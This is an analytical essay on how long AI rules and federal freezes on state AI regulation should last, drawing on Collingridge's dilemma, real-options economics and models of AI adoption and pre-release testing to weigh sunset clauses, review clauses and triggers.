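# How long AI rules and regulatory freezes should last, and what should reopen them

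## Why the duration of an AI rule matters

The duration of a law is how long it binds people before anyone has to decide whether to keep it. Most statutes stay in force until a legislature repeals them. Choosing a duration is unusually hard for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) because of capability uncertainty, meaning that legislators do not know what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, or when.

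The question of how long a law should last applies to both AI obligations and regulatory freezes. An obligation is a legal duty on those who develop or use AI, such as a requirement that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) report serious incidents. A regulatory freeze stops some or all authorities from making or enforcing rules on a subject, either for a set time or permanently. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI rules, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. People also call a freeze a moratorium, which can mislead because a moratorium in other fields usually halts the technology rather than the rule-making.

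Supporters of obligations and supporters of freezes tend to be on opposite sides, but both ask a legislature to commit itself before the facts are in, and both can get the timing wrong. Legislators who impose an obligation too early may aim it at the wrong thing. The European Commission's first proposal for an AI Act, in early 2021, ran to over 100 pages but never used the term "large language model" (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), as Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. An obligation can also come too late, after the harm has spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. And an obligation can last too long. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives two examples of legal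 wording that made sense until vehicles could steer themselves: maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and traffic law in many states still makes it a crime to leave a car unattended.

A freeze can fail in the same ways. Congress might impose one before anyone knows which harms the states will need to deal with, or after the states have legislated and companies have paid to comply, when a freeze saves much less. Or it might choose a term that lasts longer than the uncertainty that was the reason for waiting.

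### The vocabulary of time limits

One hypothetical example can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose a state passes a law that requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents within three days.

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress barred states from enforcing any incident-reporting duty, a state's three-day reporting rule could no longer be enforced. Congress could instead choose *floor preemption*, which removes weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place. A federal duty to report within fifteen days would then override a state's thirty-day rule but not the three-day one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained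 that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The state's reporting duty, for example, might lapse on December 31, 2029. A *review clause* orders a body to re-examine the law by a set date while the law stays in force. The state's attorney general might have to report by the end of 2028 on whether the duty is useful. To have a law reconsidered in response to events rather than on a set date, a legislature needs a *trigger*, a defined event or measurement that obliges or permits an authority to reopen a rule or end a freeze. For example, the attorney general might have to revisit the reporting duty once developers file more than fifty reports in a year.

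The *response lag* is the time between a signal that the law should change and the day the change takes effect. If the fifty-first report arrives in March 2028 and the amended rule takes effect in July 2029, the lag is sixteen months. A *regulatory sandbox* is a scheme in which firms test products for a limited time under relaxed or adapted rules, supervised by a regulator. For example, the state might let a start-up try a diagnostic system in two hospitals for a year.

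The *default at expiry* is the law that applies if nobody acts by the expiry date. If the sunset in the invented case passes without a vote, the default is that developers have no duty to report. When an obligation expires, developers immediately stop having to comply with it. When a freeze expires, states can make rules again, but they have none until they write some, except where older laws take effect again. In both cases, inaction tends to leave AI unregulated.

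Suppose that states need eighteen months to pass rules once they are free to, and that a ten-year freeze proves to be a mistake at the end of its second year. If nothing reopens it, the freeze runs for another eight years, so the gap between discovering the mistake and having new state rules is nine and a half years. With a three-year freeze, the gap is two and a half years. With a trigger that lifts the freeze at once, it is eighteen months, whatever term Congress chose. Congress could also shorten the gap by repealing the freeze early, but how likely that is depends on how hard the law has become to change.

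### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of why new technologies are hard to control comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, while a technology is young and society can still steer it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The writer Evgeny Morozov chose a shorter version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

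*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes two separate problems, a shortage of knowledge followed by a shortage of control. Knowledge comes late because a technology's effects depend on what products companies build with it, how widely those products spread, and how people change their habits around them. Control then weakens because the same spread creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology in use. The article adds that these groups usually organize before opponents do, because an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete, immediate, and concentrated among identifiable people, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed, and shared by everyone.

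Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to prefer decisions that are inexpensive to correct. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he did not claim the dilemma proves regulation must fail, though people often cite it that way. Genus and Stirling set out his notion of control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that less is lost if the choice was wrong. He also valued "insensitivity to error", which means that people find and fix the mistake quickly, and the final result is little worse than if they had chosen correctly at the start. Collingridge had technologies in mind, such as nuclear power and high-rise housing, but the same test applies fairly well to statutes. A law has a low control cost if legislators can find out soon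 that it is wrong and can change it without great expense.

The evidence in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, suggests that the dilemma is less binding in practice than its starkest versions imply. When a new technology does harm through a familiar physical route, such as exhaust fumes, regulators can understand the harm before they understand the technology. They could not calculate the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation well, but those risks were concentrated in a fairly small number of facilities run by competent organizations, and engineers could add many layers of protection. In the early 1970s, when some biologists feared what recombinant DNA might do, researchers halted the work while experts assessed it, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article acknowledges that this last case might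 have been luck.

The article's other list includes AI, alongside nanotechnology and synthetic biology, as a loosely defined bundle of capabilities under one name, with risks that depend heavily on how people use it. Legislators who regulate such a bundle are likely to define it wrongly, and small technical changes can take a product outside the definition. That judgment predates today's language models, and development and use probably now need separate judgments. A handful of companies with very large computing facilities develop frontier models, so development looks more like aviation than nanotechnology, but the use of those models is as diffuse as anything on the list. A legislature might therefore have more time to get rules on development right than rules on use, though freely downloadable models make the two harder to separate.

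### The pacing problem

The pacing problem arises because parliaments work slowly, whereas Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if they worked instantly, because it concerns what anyone can know. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The two problems compound each other. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely, when the slow process of legislating had yet to begin.

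Part of the slowness comes from procedure. Administrative lawyers use the term "ossification" for the steadily growing burden of making and changing agency rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how US agencies must produce cost-benefit analyses, pass executive review and prepare for lawsuits, so even routine rules take substantial time and staff. A rule against one form of digital deception may be useless by the time it takes effect. Legislators end up either acting without enough facts or not acting at all.

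Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone and let courts apply general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. General standards such as "reasonable care" do age better than specific rules, because a judge decides what they require later, when the facts are known. But his own main example shows that courts can take decades to settle what a law means. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute of the 1980s, made it an offense to exceed one's authorized access to a computer. Once office computers were common, prosecutors and employers could apply those words to an employee who checked private email against company policy. Lower courts disagreed about this reading until 2021, when the Supreme Court adopted a narrower one, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

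The statute outlived its purpose, as Dickinson argues, and judges provided the remedy, but they took decades. In the meantime, Congress amended the statute and made it even broader, according to the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Dickinson cites. Legislators who reopen a law to fix it may instead make it worse.

### How a rule, or the lack of one, locks in

Lock-in occurs when a rule, or the absence of one, has become too difficult to change, legally or politically. It can have several causes, which often combine.

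Each time a legislature replaces an AI rule, companies must pay to adapt to the new one. That cost counts against replacing a rule, and it adds up if the legislature changes its mind every year. Money already spent complying with the old rule is, strictly speaking, no reason to keep a bad one, even though a developer that has hired auditors, rebuilt its record-keeping and rewritten its contracts cannot get that money back.

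Established firms may also come to favor a rule that a newcomer would struggle to meet. Dickinson draws on the economics of regulatory capture, in which the firms that gain from a badly designed rule are few and organized, while the public it harms is scattered and hardly notices. Officials can also come to have an interest in keeping a rule, since their agency's budget and staff may depend on it.

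Duration also matters because legislative gridlock preserves whatever law exists. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of federal AI bills on selected topics, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. As of late September, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A Congress like that would have trouble ending a freeze early, and just as much trouble fixing a federal obligation that had gone wrong.

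Rules also have lasting effects through the technology installed under them. These effects are slower to appear and perhaps the hardest to reverse. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear reactors. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favor the same designs. Light-water reactors took over the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors. Because the rules had shaped what companies built, changing them later could not quickly change the reactors.

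Last, some harm is permanent, and a later law can only prevent further cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the late clean-up of air pollution as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse. A rule can also do permanent damage if it stops a line of research that nobody takes up again, but such losses are much harder to observe.

Most of these channels work just as well when there is no rule. Companies build products and business models around the freedom they have, investors price it in, and customers come to depend on the result. A group of bereaved parents made a related argument to senators in 2025. One of them, Megan Garcia, wrote in a letter quoted in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that without federal action, the proposed ten-year freeze on state rules would give AI companies "a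 license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Her point was about accountability during the freeze. The lock-in argument also covers what happens after it ends, when states would face an industry that had grown for ten more years and had much more to lose from new rules.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reports the work of Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear. They argue that political pressure leads officials to resolve this uncertainty optimistically, and that overfishing follows even where laws exist to prevent it. If AI is similar, a freeze that Congress adopts to wait for better evidence will end in a debate about what the evidence means, and the companies that grew up under the freeze will be among the loudest participants.

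Legislators who make an AI rule or a regulatory freeze permanent ignore the likelihood that they will learn something later. A very short term brings repeated compliance costs and the risk that a gridlocked legislature lets a good rule lapse. Legislators therefore have to decide how long an obligation or a freeze should bind, and which events or measurements should reopen it sooner.

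## Real-options theory: what waiting is worth

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly, hard-to-reverse step later, when the decision-maker knows more. The name comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. Economists use the same reasoning to calculate what a decision-maker loses by committing too early. A legislature can use this calculation to judge when uncertainty about AI is a reason to wait and when it is a reason to act now and revise later.

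Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 to build a factory that produces one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so a firm that builds now can expect to gain $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain in today's money is $386. Waiting is worth $86 more because the firm avoids building a factory that would be worth less than it cost.

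Waiting has this value only because the firm cannot recover its $800 and can still build next year. If it could sell the factory back at full price, or if this year were its only chance to build, it should build now.

### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists developed a version of this idea to decide what to do with wild land. Arrow and Fisher made the basic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar one that year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the basic argument with a planner who decides, in each of two periods, whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent. The planner does not yet know the future benefits of either choice but will learn them before the second period.

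Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced unknown future benefits with their average and compared the totals. This shortcut undervalues preservation, even for a planner who does not mind risk, because only a planner who preserves the land can still pick the better use once those benefits are known.

The extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as "the value of information gained by delaying a decision" to do something irreversible. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, makes the definition exact. Suppose that going ahead in the second period would bring a net benefit B, that not going ahead would bring nothing, and that E stands for the average over all the possibilities. Then:

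quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

Both terms assume that the planner has waited. In the first, the planner learns B and then chooses, and in the second, the planner chooses knowing only the average of B. The difference is therefore the value of learning B to a planner who has kept the decision open. It is never negative, since a planner can always ignore new information.

Quasi-option value is only part of the case for waiting. Traeger adds a "simple option value", the benefit of being able to start later even if nothing new is learned. The planner should go ahead now only if the net benefit of starting now exceeds the sum of the two values.

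Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) brought real options to a wide audience, measure something slightly different, namely how much better off a decision-maker is with the chance to postpone than with a now-or-never choice. Traeger shows that the two measures can differ, contrary to Fisher's argument that they were equivalent. When going ahead at once is clearly best, the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, but the quasi-option value can still be positive because a planner who had waited would have benefited from learning.

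The irreversibility effect, which favors keeping options open, is common but not universal. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

### How large the margin should be

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can delay the canal, but it cannot restore the park's ecology after building it. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and McDonald and Siegel worked out how large that margin should be.

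Let I be the cost of the project, which nobody can recover, and V the present value of its benefits. V drifts up and down at random, so the government always knows what the project would be worth today but never what it will be worth later. The best policy is to go ahead once V reaches a threshold V*. In the notation of Pindyck's 1990 paper:

V* = I · b/(b − 1)

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

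Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The payout rate δ is the share of the project's value that the option's owner forgoes each year by not having the project. When the project's value V rises by 1 percent, the option's value rises by about b percent.

If interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, the second formula simplifies to b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). At 20 percent volatility, b is 2 and the threshold is twice the cost. At 40 percent, b is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7 times the cost. As volatility falls toward zero, the threshold falls toward the cost, which gives the ordinary rule of going ahead whenever benefits exceed costs. McDonald and Siegel (1986) likewise report in the journal version of their paper that, under reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until benefits are twice the costs.

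The benefits of an AI rule may not need to reach two or three times its costs before legislators adopt it, because the threshold depends on the payout rate and on whether the cost is sunk. The payout rate is the harm that the rule would prevent each year, as a share of the rule's total value. At 20 percent volatility, raising the payout rate from 4 percent to 8 lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to about 1.4, so a legislature has less reason to wait when the harm is already happening. The threshold is higher than the cost because the cost is sunk, and McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if the investor could always recover the cost. A legislature therefore has less need to wait before adopting a rule that costs less to undo, which matches Collingridge's preference for decisions that are inexpensive to correct.

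### A rule over two periods

Suppose, for example, that an AI rule costs 30 per period. It averts damage of 100 per period if a certain harm turns out to be severe, and nothing otherwise. Before the second period, the legislature learns whether the harm is severe. There is no discounting, and for now we assume the legislature always acts correctly on what it learns.

At a 40 percent chance of severe harm, the rule has an expected net benefit of 10 in the first period (40 of averted damage minus 30 of cost). A permanent rule brings 10 in each period, or 20 in total. A revisable rule also brings 10 in the first period, but the legislature keeps it for the second only if the harm is severe. Keeping it in that case is worth 70, so the 40 percent chance of severe harm adds 28, for a total of 38. Waiting until the second period, and adopting a rule then only if the harm is severe, is worth 28,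 while a freeze that covers both periods is worth nothing.

| Policy | 40% chance of severe harm | 20% chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 20 | −20 |
| Revisable rule | 38 | 4 |
| Waiting | 28 | 14 |
| Two-period freeze | 0 | 0 |

At 40 percent, the permanent rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test but is still worse than waiting. A legislature that waited but learned nothing would adopt the rule in the second period anyway, for an expected value of 10, which is the simple option value. Learning adds 18, the quasi-option value. Waiting is therefore worth 28, compared with 20 for the permanent rule.

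A revisable rule is better than either a permanent rule now or waiting. People debating whether to regulate now or wait can easily miss this option if both sides assume that whatever Congress passes will be permanent.

At 20 percent, waiting is worth 14 and the revisable rule is worth 4. The difference between the two policies always equals the rule's expected value in the first period, which is minus 10 here and plus 10 in the other case. The legislature learns the same thing either way and can repeal the rule at no loss, so uncertainty about the second period doesn't affect the choice. The legislature should adopt the rule now if the rule's expected value in the first period is positive.

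It matters a great deal to the choice between waiting and a freeze. Both leave AI without the rule in the first period, but the two-period freeze also stops the legislature from using what it has learned, so it loses the entire 28 or 14. People who defend a long freeze because nobody yet understands AI are arguing for waiting, and their argument supports a freeze only until the facts are known. In this example, a one-period freeze would be worth as much as waiting, and adding a second period would lose that value.

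### When the legislature might not act

A gridlocked legislature may learn that the harm is severe and still do nothing. Let q be the chance that it acts in the second period. If it does not act, a rule with only a review clause stays in force, and one with a sunset clause lapses.

| First-period choice | 40% chance of severe harm | 20% chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that stays by default | 20 + 18q | −20 + 24q |
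| Rule that lapses by default | 10 + 28q | −10 + 14q |
| Waiting | 28q | 14q |

If the legislature is certain to act (q = 1), the default makes no difference. If it acts half the time and the chance of severe harm is 40 percent, the rule that stays is worth 29 and the rule that lapses is worth 24. If the chance of severe harm is 20 percent, the rule that stays is worth −8 and the rule that lapses is worth −3, but waiting is better than both, at 7.

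The advantage of a rule that stays over one that lapses is (1 − q)(100p − 30), where p is the chance of severe harm. This is positive when p is above 30 percent, which is also when the rule is worth its cost on present evidence. A legislature that may be unable to act later should therefore make the default whatever it would choose for the second period if it had to choose today. The default matters more when the legislature is less likely to act.

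This is a reason not to treat a sunset clause as a neutral precaution. If legislators pass a rule because they believe it already does more good than harm, then by their estimate it should stay in place by default. A sunset clause makes more sense for a rule that they expect to do more harm than good at first but adopt for another reason, such as to learn from its effects.

Waiting loses more value than the other options when the legislature is idle, because all its value comes from acting later. At 40 percent, waiting beats even a permanent rule only if q is above about 71 percent. How often legislatures revise their laws on time is an empirical question, but a Congress that passes almost no AI legislation would struggle to do it that often.

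### Costs and harms that nobody can undo

So far we have assumed that the legislature can start and stop the rule freely. In practice, some compliance costs are sunk and some harms are permanent. For example, a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them.

Suppose adopting the rule costs a further 20, paid once and unrecoverable, while the chance of severe harm stays at 40 percent and the legislature is certain to act. The revisable rule is now worth 18, because the legislature pays the 20 immediately. Waiting is now slightly better, because the legislature pays only if the harm proves severe, and the expected gain is 40 percent of 50, or 20.

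Now suppose that severe harm in the first period also causes a lasting loss of 30 if no rule prevents it. The early rule has a 40 percent chance of averting that loss, which adds 12 to its value. Acting now is then worth 30, and waiting is still worth 20.

With a sunk cost K and a lasting loss L, acting now is better whenever 10 + 0.4L is greater than 0.6K. The sunk cost is weighted by the probability that the harm is not severe, because only then would the legislature regret incurring it, and the lasting loss is weighted by the probability that the harm is severe.

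Pindyck (1998) examines these two forces in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Pollution rules impose sunk costs, such as the scrubbers power companies have to install, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that ignores this is biased toward adopting a policy. But pollution can also do permanent damage, so early action brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", and ignoring that biases the analysis against adoption.

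In Pindyck's numerical example, a policy to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. Each ton of accumulated pollution does $20 of damage per year, but that figure changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent. An ordinary calculation would favor the policy once the damage exceeded $16. Pindyck's threshold is $32, exactly double, because the same factor of b/(b − 1) applies. The current damage is below that threshold, so society should wait. At 40 percent volatility the threshold is almost $60. The thresholds are lower when pollution lingers longer, because delay then does more lasting damage.

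The choice between acting and waiting can be very close. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares adopting a $2 billion policy at once with waiting ten years to learn whether the yearly damage per ton will be $10 or $30. Waiting is better by $87 million if the pollution decays at 2 percent a year, but adopting the policy now is better by $162 million if it decays at 1 percent. Neither rate is unreasonable, and the uncertainty about damage is the same in both cases, so its size alone does not determine whether to wait.

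The same paper describes a "good news principle". If the possible damage is $0 or $40 per ton instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same but the range is wider, and waiting becomes better by $506 million. The worse worst case doesn't favor early action in this model, because society will adopt the policy in that case anyway. Waiting helps only by sparing society the cost of the policy if the damage turns out to be small, and with the wider range the damage might be zero.

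The result that matters most for how long laws should last is that the value of being able to repeal a policy depends on how much of its cost society can recover. If repeal after ten years recovers 90 percent of the cost, and everything else is as in the original example, adopting the policy now is better than waiting by $98 million. If repeal recovers less than 62.5 percent, the right to repeal is worth nothing, because keeping the policy is cheaper than abandoning it even when the damage turns out to be low. A review clause in an AI law might fail for the same reason if companies have already spent nearly everything that compliance will ever cost them, since repeal would then save little. The clause is worth more if most of the costs recur, as with annual audits, and stop on repeal.

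A legislature can also act in stages. In Pindyck's 1998 model, when emissions can be cut gradually, each further cut has its own threshold, so cheaper cuts come before expensive ones. Greater uncertainty makes the first cut smaller. For AI, this favors starting with obligations that cost little to set up, such as incident reporting, and delaying those that would require companies to redesign their products.

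Real-options theory doesn't settle whether uncertainty favors early or late action in general. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad, who found that when a policy's costs are partly sunk, uncertainty could call for doing either more or less at the start. The answer depends on how large the sunk costs are relative to the permanent harms, which people who disagree about AI regulation tend to estimate very differently.

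### Where the comparison with options breaks down

All these calculations require probabilities, and for AI nobody has reliable ones. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004), a business strategy paper, draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Real-options methods are well suited to risk. An analyst can estimate the volatility of a copper mine's value from past copper prices, but there is no such history for the value of an incident-reporting law. Thresholds of 2 or 3.7 times the cost are therefore useful as a warning that the margin can be large, but a legislature could not apply the specific numbers.

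Some comparisons in the two-period example don't depend on how likely the harm is to be severe. A revisable rule and a permanent rule are both worth 140 over two periods if the harm is severe, but if it is not, the revisable rule loses 30 and the permanent rule loses 60. Waiting is worth 70 more than a two-period freeze if the harm is severe, and the same as the freeze if it is not. So a legislature that reliably revises its laws well can prefer revisable rules to permanent ones, and waiting to a long freeze, without knowing any probabilities. It does need probabilities to choose between a revisable rule and waiting. If a legislature tends to make laws worse when it reopens them, as Congress arguably did with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a permanent rule may be better than a revisable one.

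Another problem is that waiting alone may not reveal the facts. The holder of a share option can watch the market price without affecting it, which Adner and Levinthal call a "wait and see" setting. They contrast it with "act and see", where people learn only by acting. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) applies a similar distinction to companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and finds that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs.

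The earlier results can reverse if the legislature discovers how severe the harm is only while the rule is in force, perhaps because the rule makes developers report incidents. At a 20 percent chance of severe harm, waiting is then worth nothing, since the legislature would know no more in the second period than in the first and would still decline to act. The revisable rule is still worth 4, because it loses 10 in the first period but produces information worth 14. A sunset clause is a sensible default for rules that produce information in this way.

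A rule can also prevent learning, since banning a use of AI might mean that nobody finds out whether it was dangerous. If the legislature learns the severity only when there is no rule, the value of the revisable rule at a 40 percent chance of severe harm falls from 38 to 20, and waiting, at 28, becomes the better choice. Before deciding how long to wait, legislators should therefore ask where the evidence will come from and whether the rule or the freeze would help produce it.

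An option is worth something only if its holder will use it. Tewari summarizes Adner and Levinthal's conditions as a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. In the two-period example, q measures how credible the right is. If q is zero, waiting is worth nothing, the same as a two-period freeze.

Adner and Levinthal focus mainly on companies that start a project believing they can abandon it, then don't abandon it, partly because nobody can prove that a project has failed. Its managers can always say it needs more time or a different market, and their careers may depend on its survival. People at one technology firm used the name "death row" for projects formally marked for termination that kept getting reprieves.

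AI laws could have the same problem, because those who benefit from a rule or a freeze can always ask for more time or more evidence. Unless legislators agree in advance on what would count as failure, a scheduled review may turn into a negotiation with those beneficiaries.

Adner and Levinthal recommend that companies fix their deadlines and criteria for abandoning a project before it starts. They also warn that a company with rigid criteria may drop a project that has missed its original goal but found something else of value. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), they reply to critics who had treated such difficulties as simple problems of implementation, and insist that the tradeoff is real. The tradeoff is probably more severe for AI than for most products. Criteria written in 2026 will reflect the harms that people could imagine in 2026, and a legislature that promises to reopen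 a law only when one of those harms occurs could be bound by that promise while a different harm spreads.

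## Economic models and policy arguments on when to regulate AI

When a legislature waits before regulating AI, companies keep deploying it. Most economic models instead examine delaying the technology itself until society knows more, which usually requires a law. The value of waiting can therefore count for or against a rule, depending on whether regulation or deployment is harder to reverse and whether people learn about AI's harms by holding it back or by using it.

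### Learning from time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's capabilities.

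Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, then μ changes over time as follows:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Three years without a disaster lower μ only to about 18 percent, and ten years lower it to about 13 percent.

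A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Adoption should therefore start slowly in the least dangerous sectors, then speed up in the rest as confidence grows. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. Damage in each sector is one to five times its output, and half of the sectors that have switched are stuck. Under these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. The formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one.

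If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the first sectors switch sooner but full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress makes a disaster more damaging. It also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less.

Without regulation, companies switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A sector-specific tax would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler policy, which bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the other sectors free to choose. They prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation. Such a ban is in effect an obligation with a sunset clause, and how long it should last depends on how quickly society learns. At the learning rate in their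 example, a three-year ban would expire when people knew little more than at the start.

The result depends on the model's assumption that society learns just as fast when nobody uses the technology as when everybody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this partly as a simplification and partly because people can recognize many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. They acknowledge that early use might increase the risk or help people learn.

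In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies to them by changing that assumption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption. The planner therefore learns nothing if nobody uses AI, and learns the truth by the second period if everybody does.

Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period, d the damage if AI is harmful (with d greater than b), μ the chance that it is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can stop using AI after bad news, adopting it fully at once is worth:

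b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the benefit and the expected damage in the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if AI has proved safe. If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, a planner who ignored learning would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. One who considered learning would adopt it at any chance up to about 39 percent, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

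If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to balance learning against getting stuck. With the same numbers and a 20 percent chance of harm, the best first-period rate of adoption is about 69 percent, when a planner who expected to learn nothing would choose 100. At a 28 percent chance of harm, the best rate is about 42 percent, when the same planner would choose zero. (These figures come from maximizing Gans's payoff functions directly, because some of the solutions printed in his January 2024 draft contain slips of algebra.)

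Gans calls the other kind of learning "lab learning" because it can happen without AI being used in the market. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best adoption rate in the first period of his model.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, faster if it looks somewhat harmful |
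| From time or laboratory work | No change | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, otherwise no change |

Laboratory tests are informative when a product behaves the same way in the market, as drugs and building materials mostly do. Gans thinks they are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond to the product. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by giving them personal tutoring. A test before release could reveal the first effect but miss the second.

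Gans's case for early adoption depends on his assumption that the planner stops a use of AI as soon as it is discovered to be harmful. In the example above, with a 35 percent chance of harm, early adoption is worthwhile only because of what society learns, and only if the authorities act on evidence of harm at least 80 percent of the time. A long regulatory freeze would make such a response much less likely. People who want AI to spread quickly so that its harms become visible therefore have a reason to oppose a law that would stop governments from responding to those harms.

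### Testing before release, and liability

A regulator might learn from an AI product's use without exposing everyone to the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer whose product benefits its users but may harm everyone else. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator should permit a full release. Otherwise it should limit the release to a test group, and then either approve the product for everybody or order its withdrawal. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm but also causes more of it, so the best size balances the two.

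Developers sometimes run such tests voluntarily. The paper's example is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider launch. But a developer counts only the harm it expects to suffer itself, so without regulation it tests on too many people and releases too many harmful products.

The obvious alternative is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains why this may not be enough. If developers and regulators agree about the risks, full liability works perfectly, because the developer then weighs the same harms as society. But suppose the regulator expects a product to do 100 of harm to other people and the developer sincerely expects 20. The developer will expect to pay only 20 in liability, so it may release the product even if the regulator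 considers it harmful on balance.

A tax charged in advance on the regulator's own estimate avoids that problem, but an optimistic developer also overestimates what a large test is worth because it expects the test to go well. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. A single tax rate for the average developer would be wrong for most of them. A cap on the number of users avoids this problem because, in the model, every developer wants to sell up to the cap whatever it believes. Liability is weaker still when a company can't pay for all the damage it might do, since it has no reason to worry about the part it can't pay.

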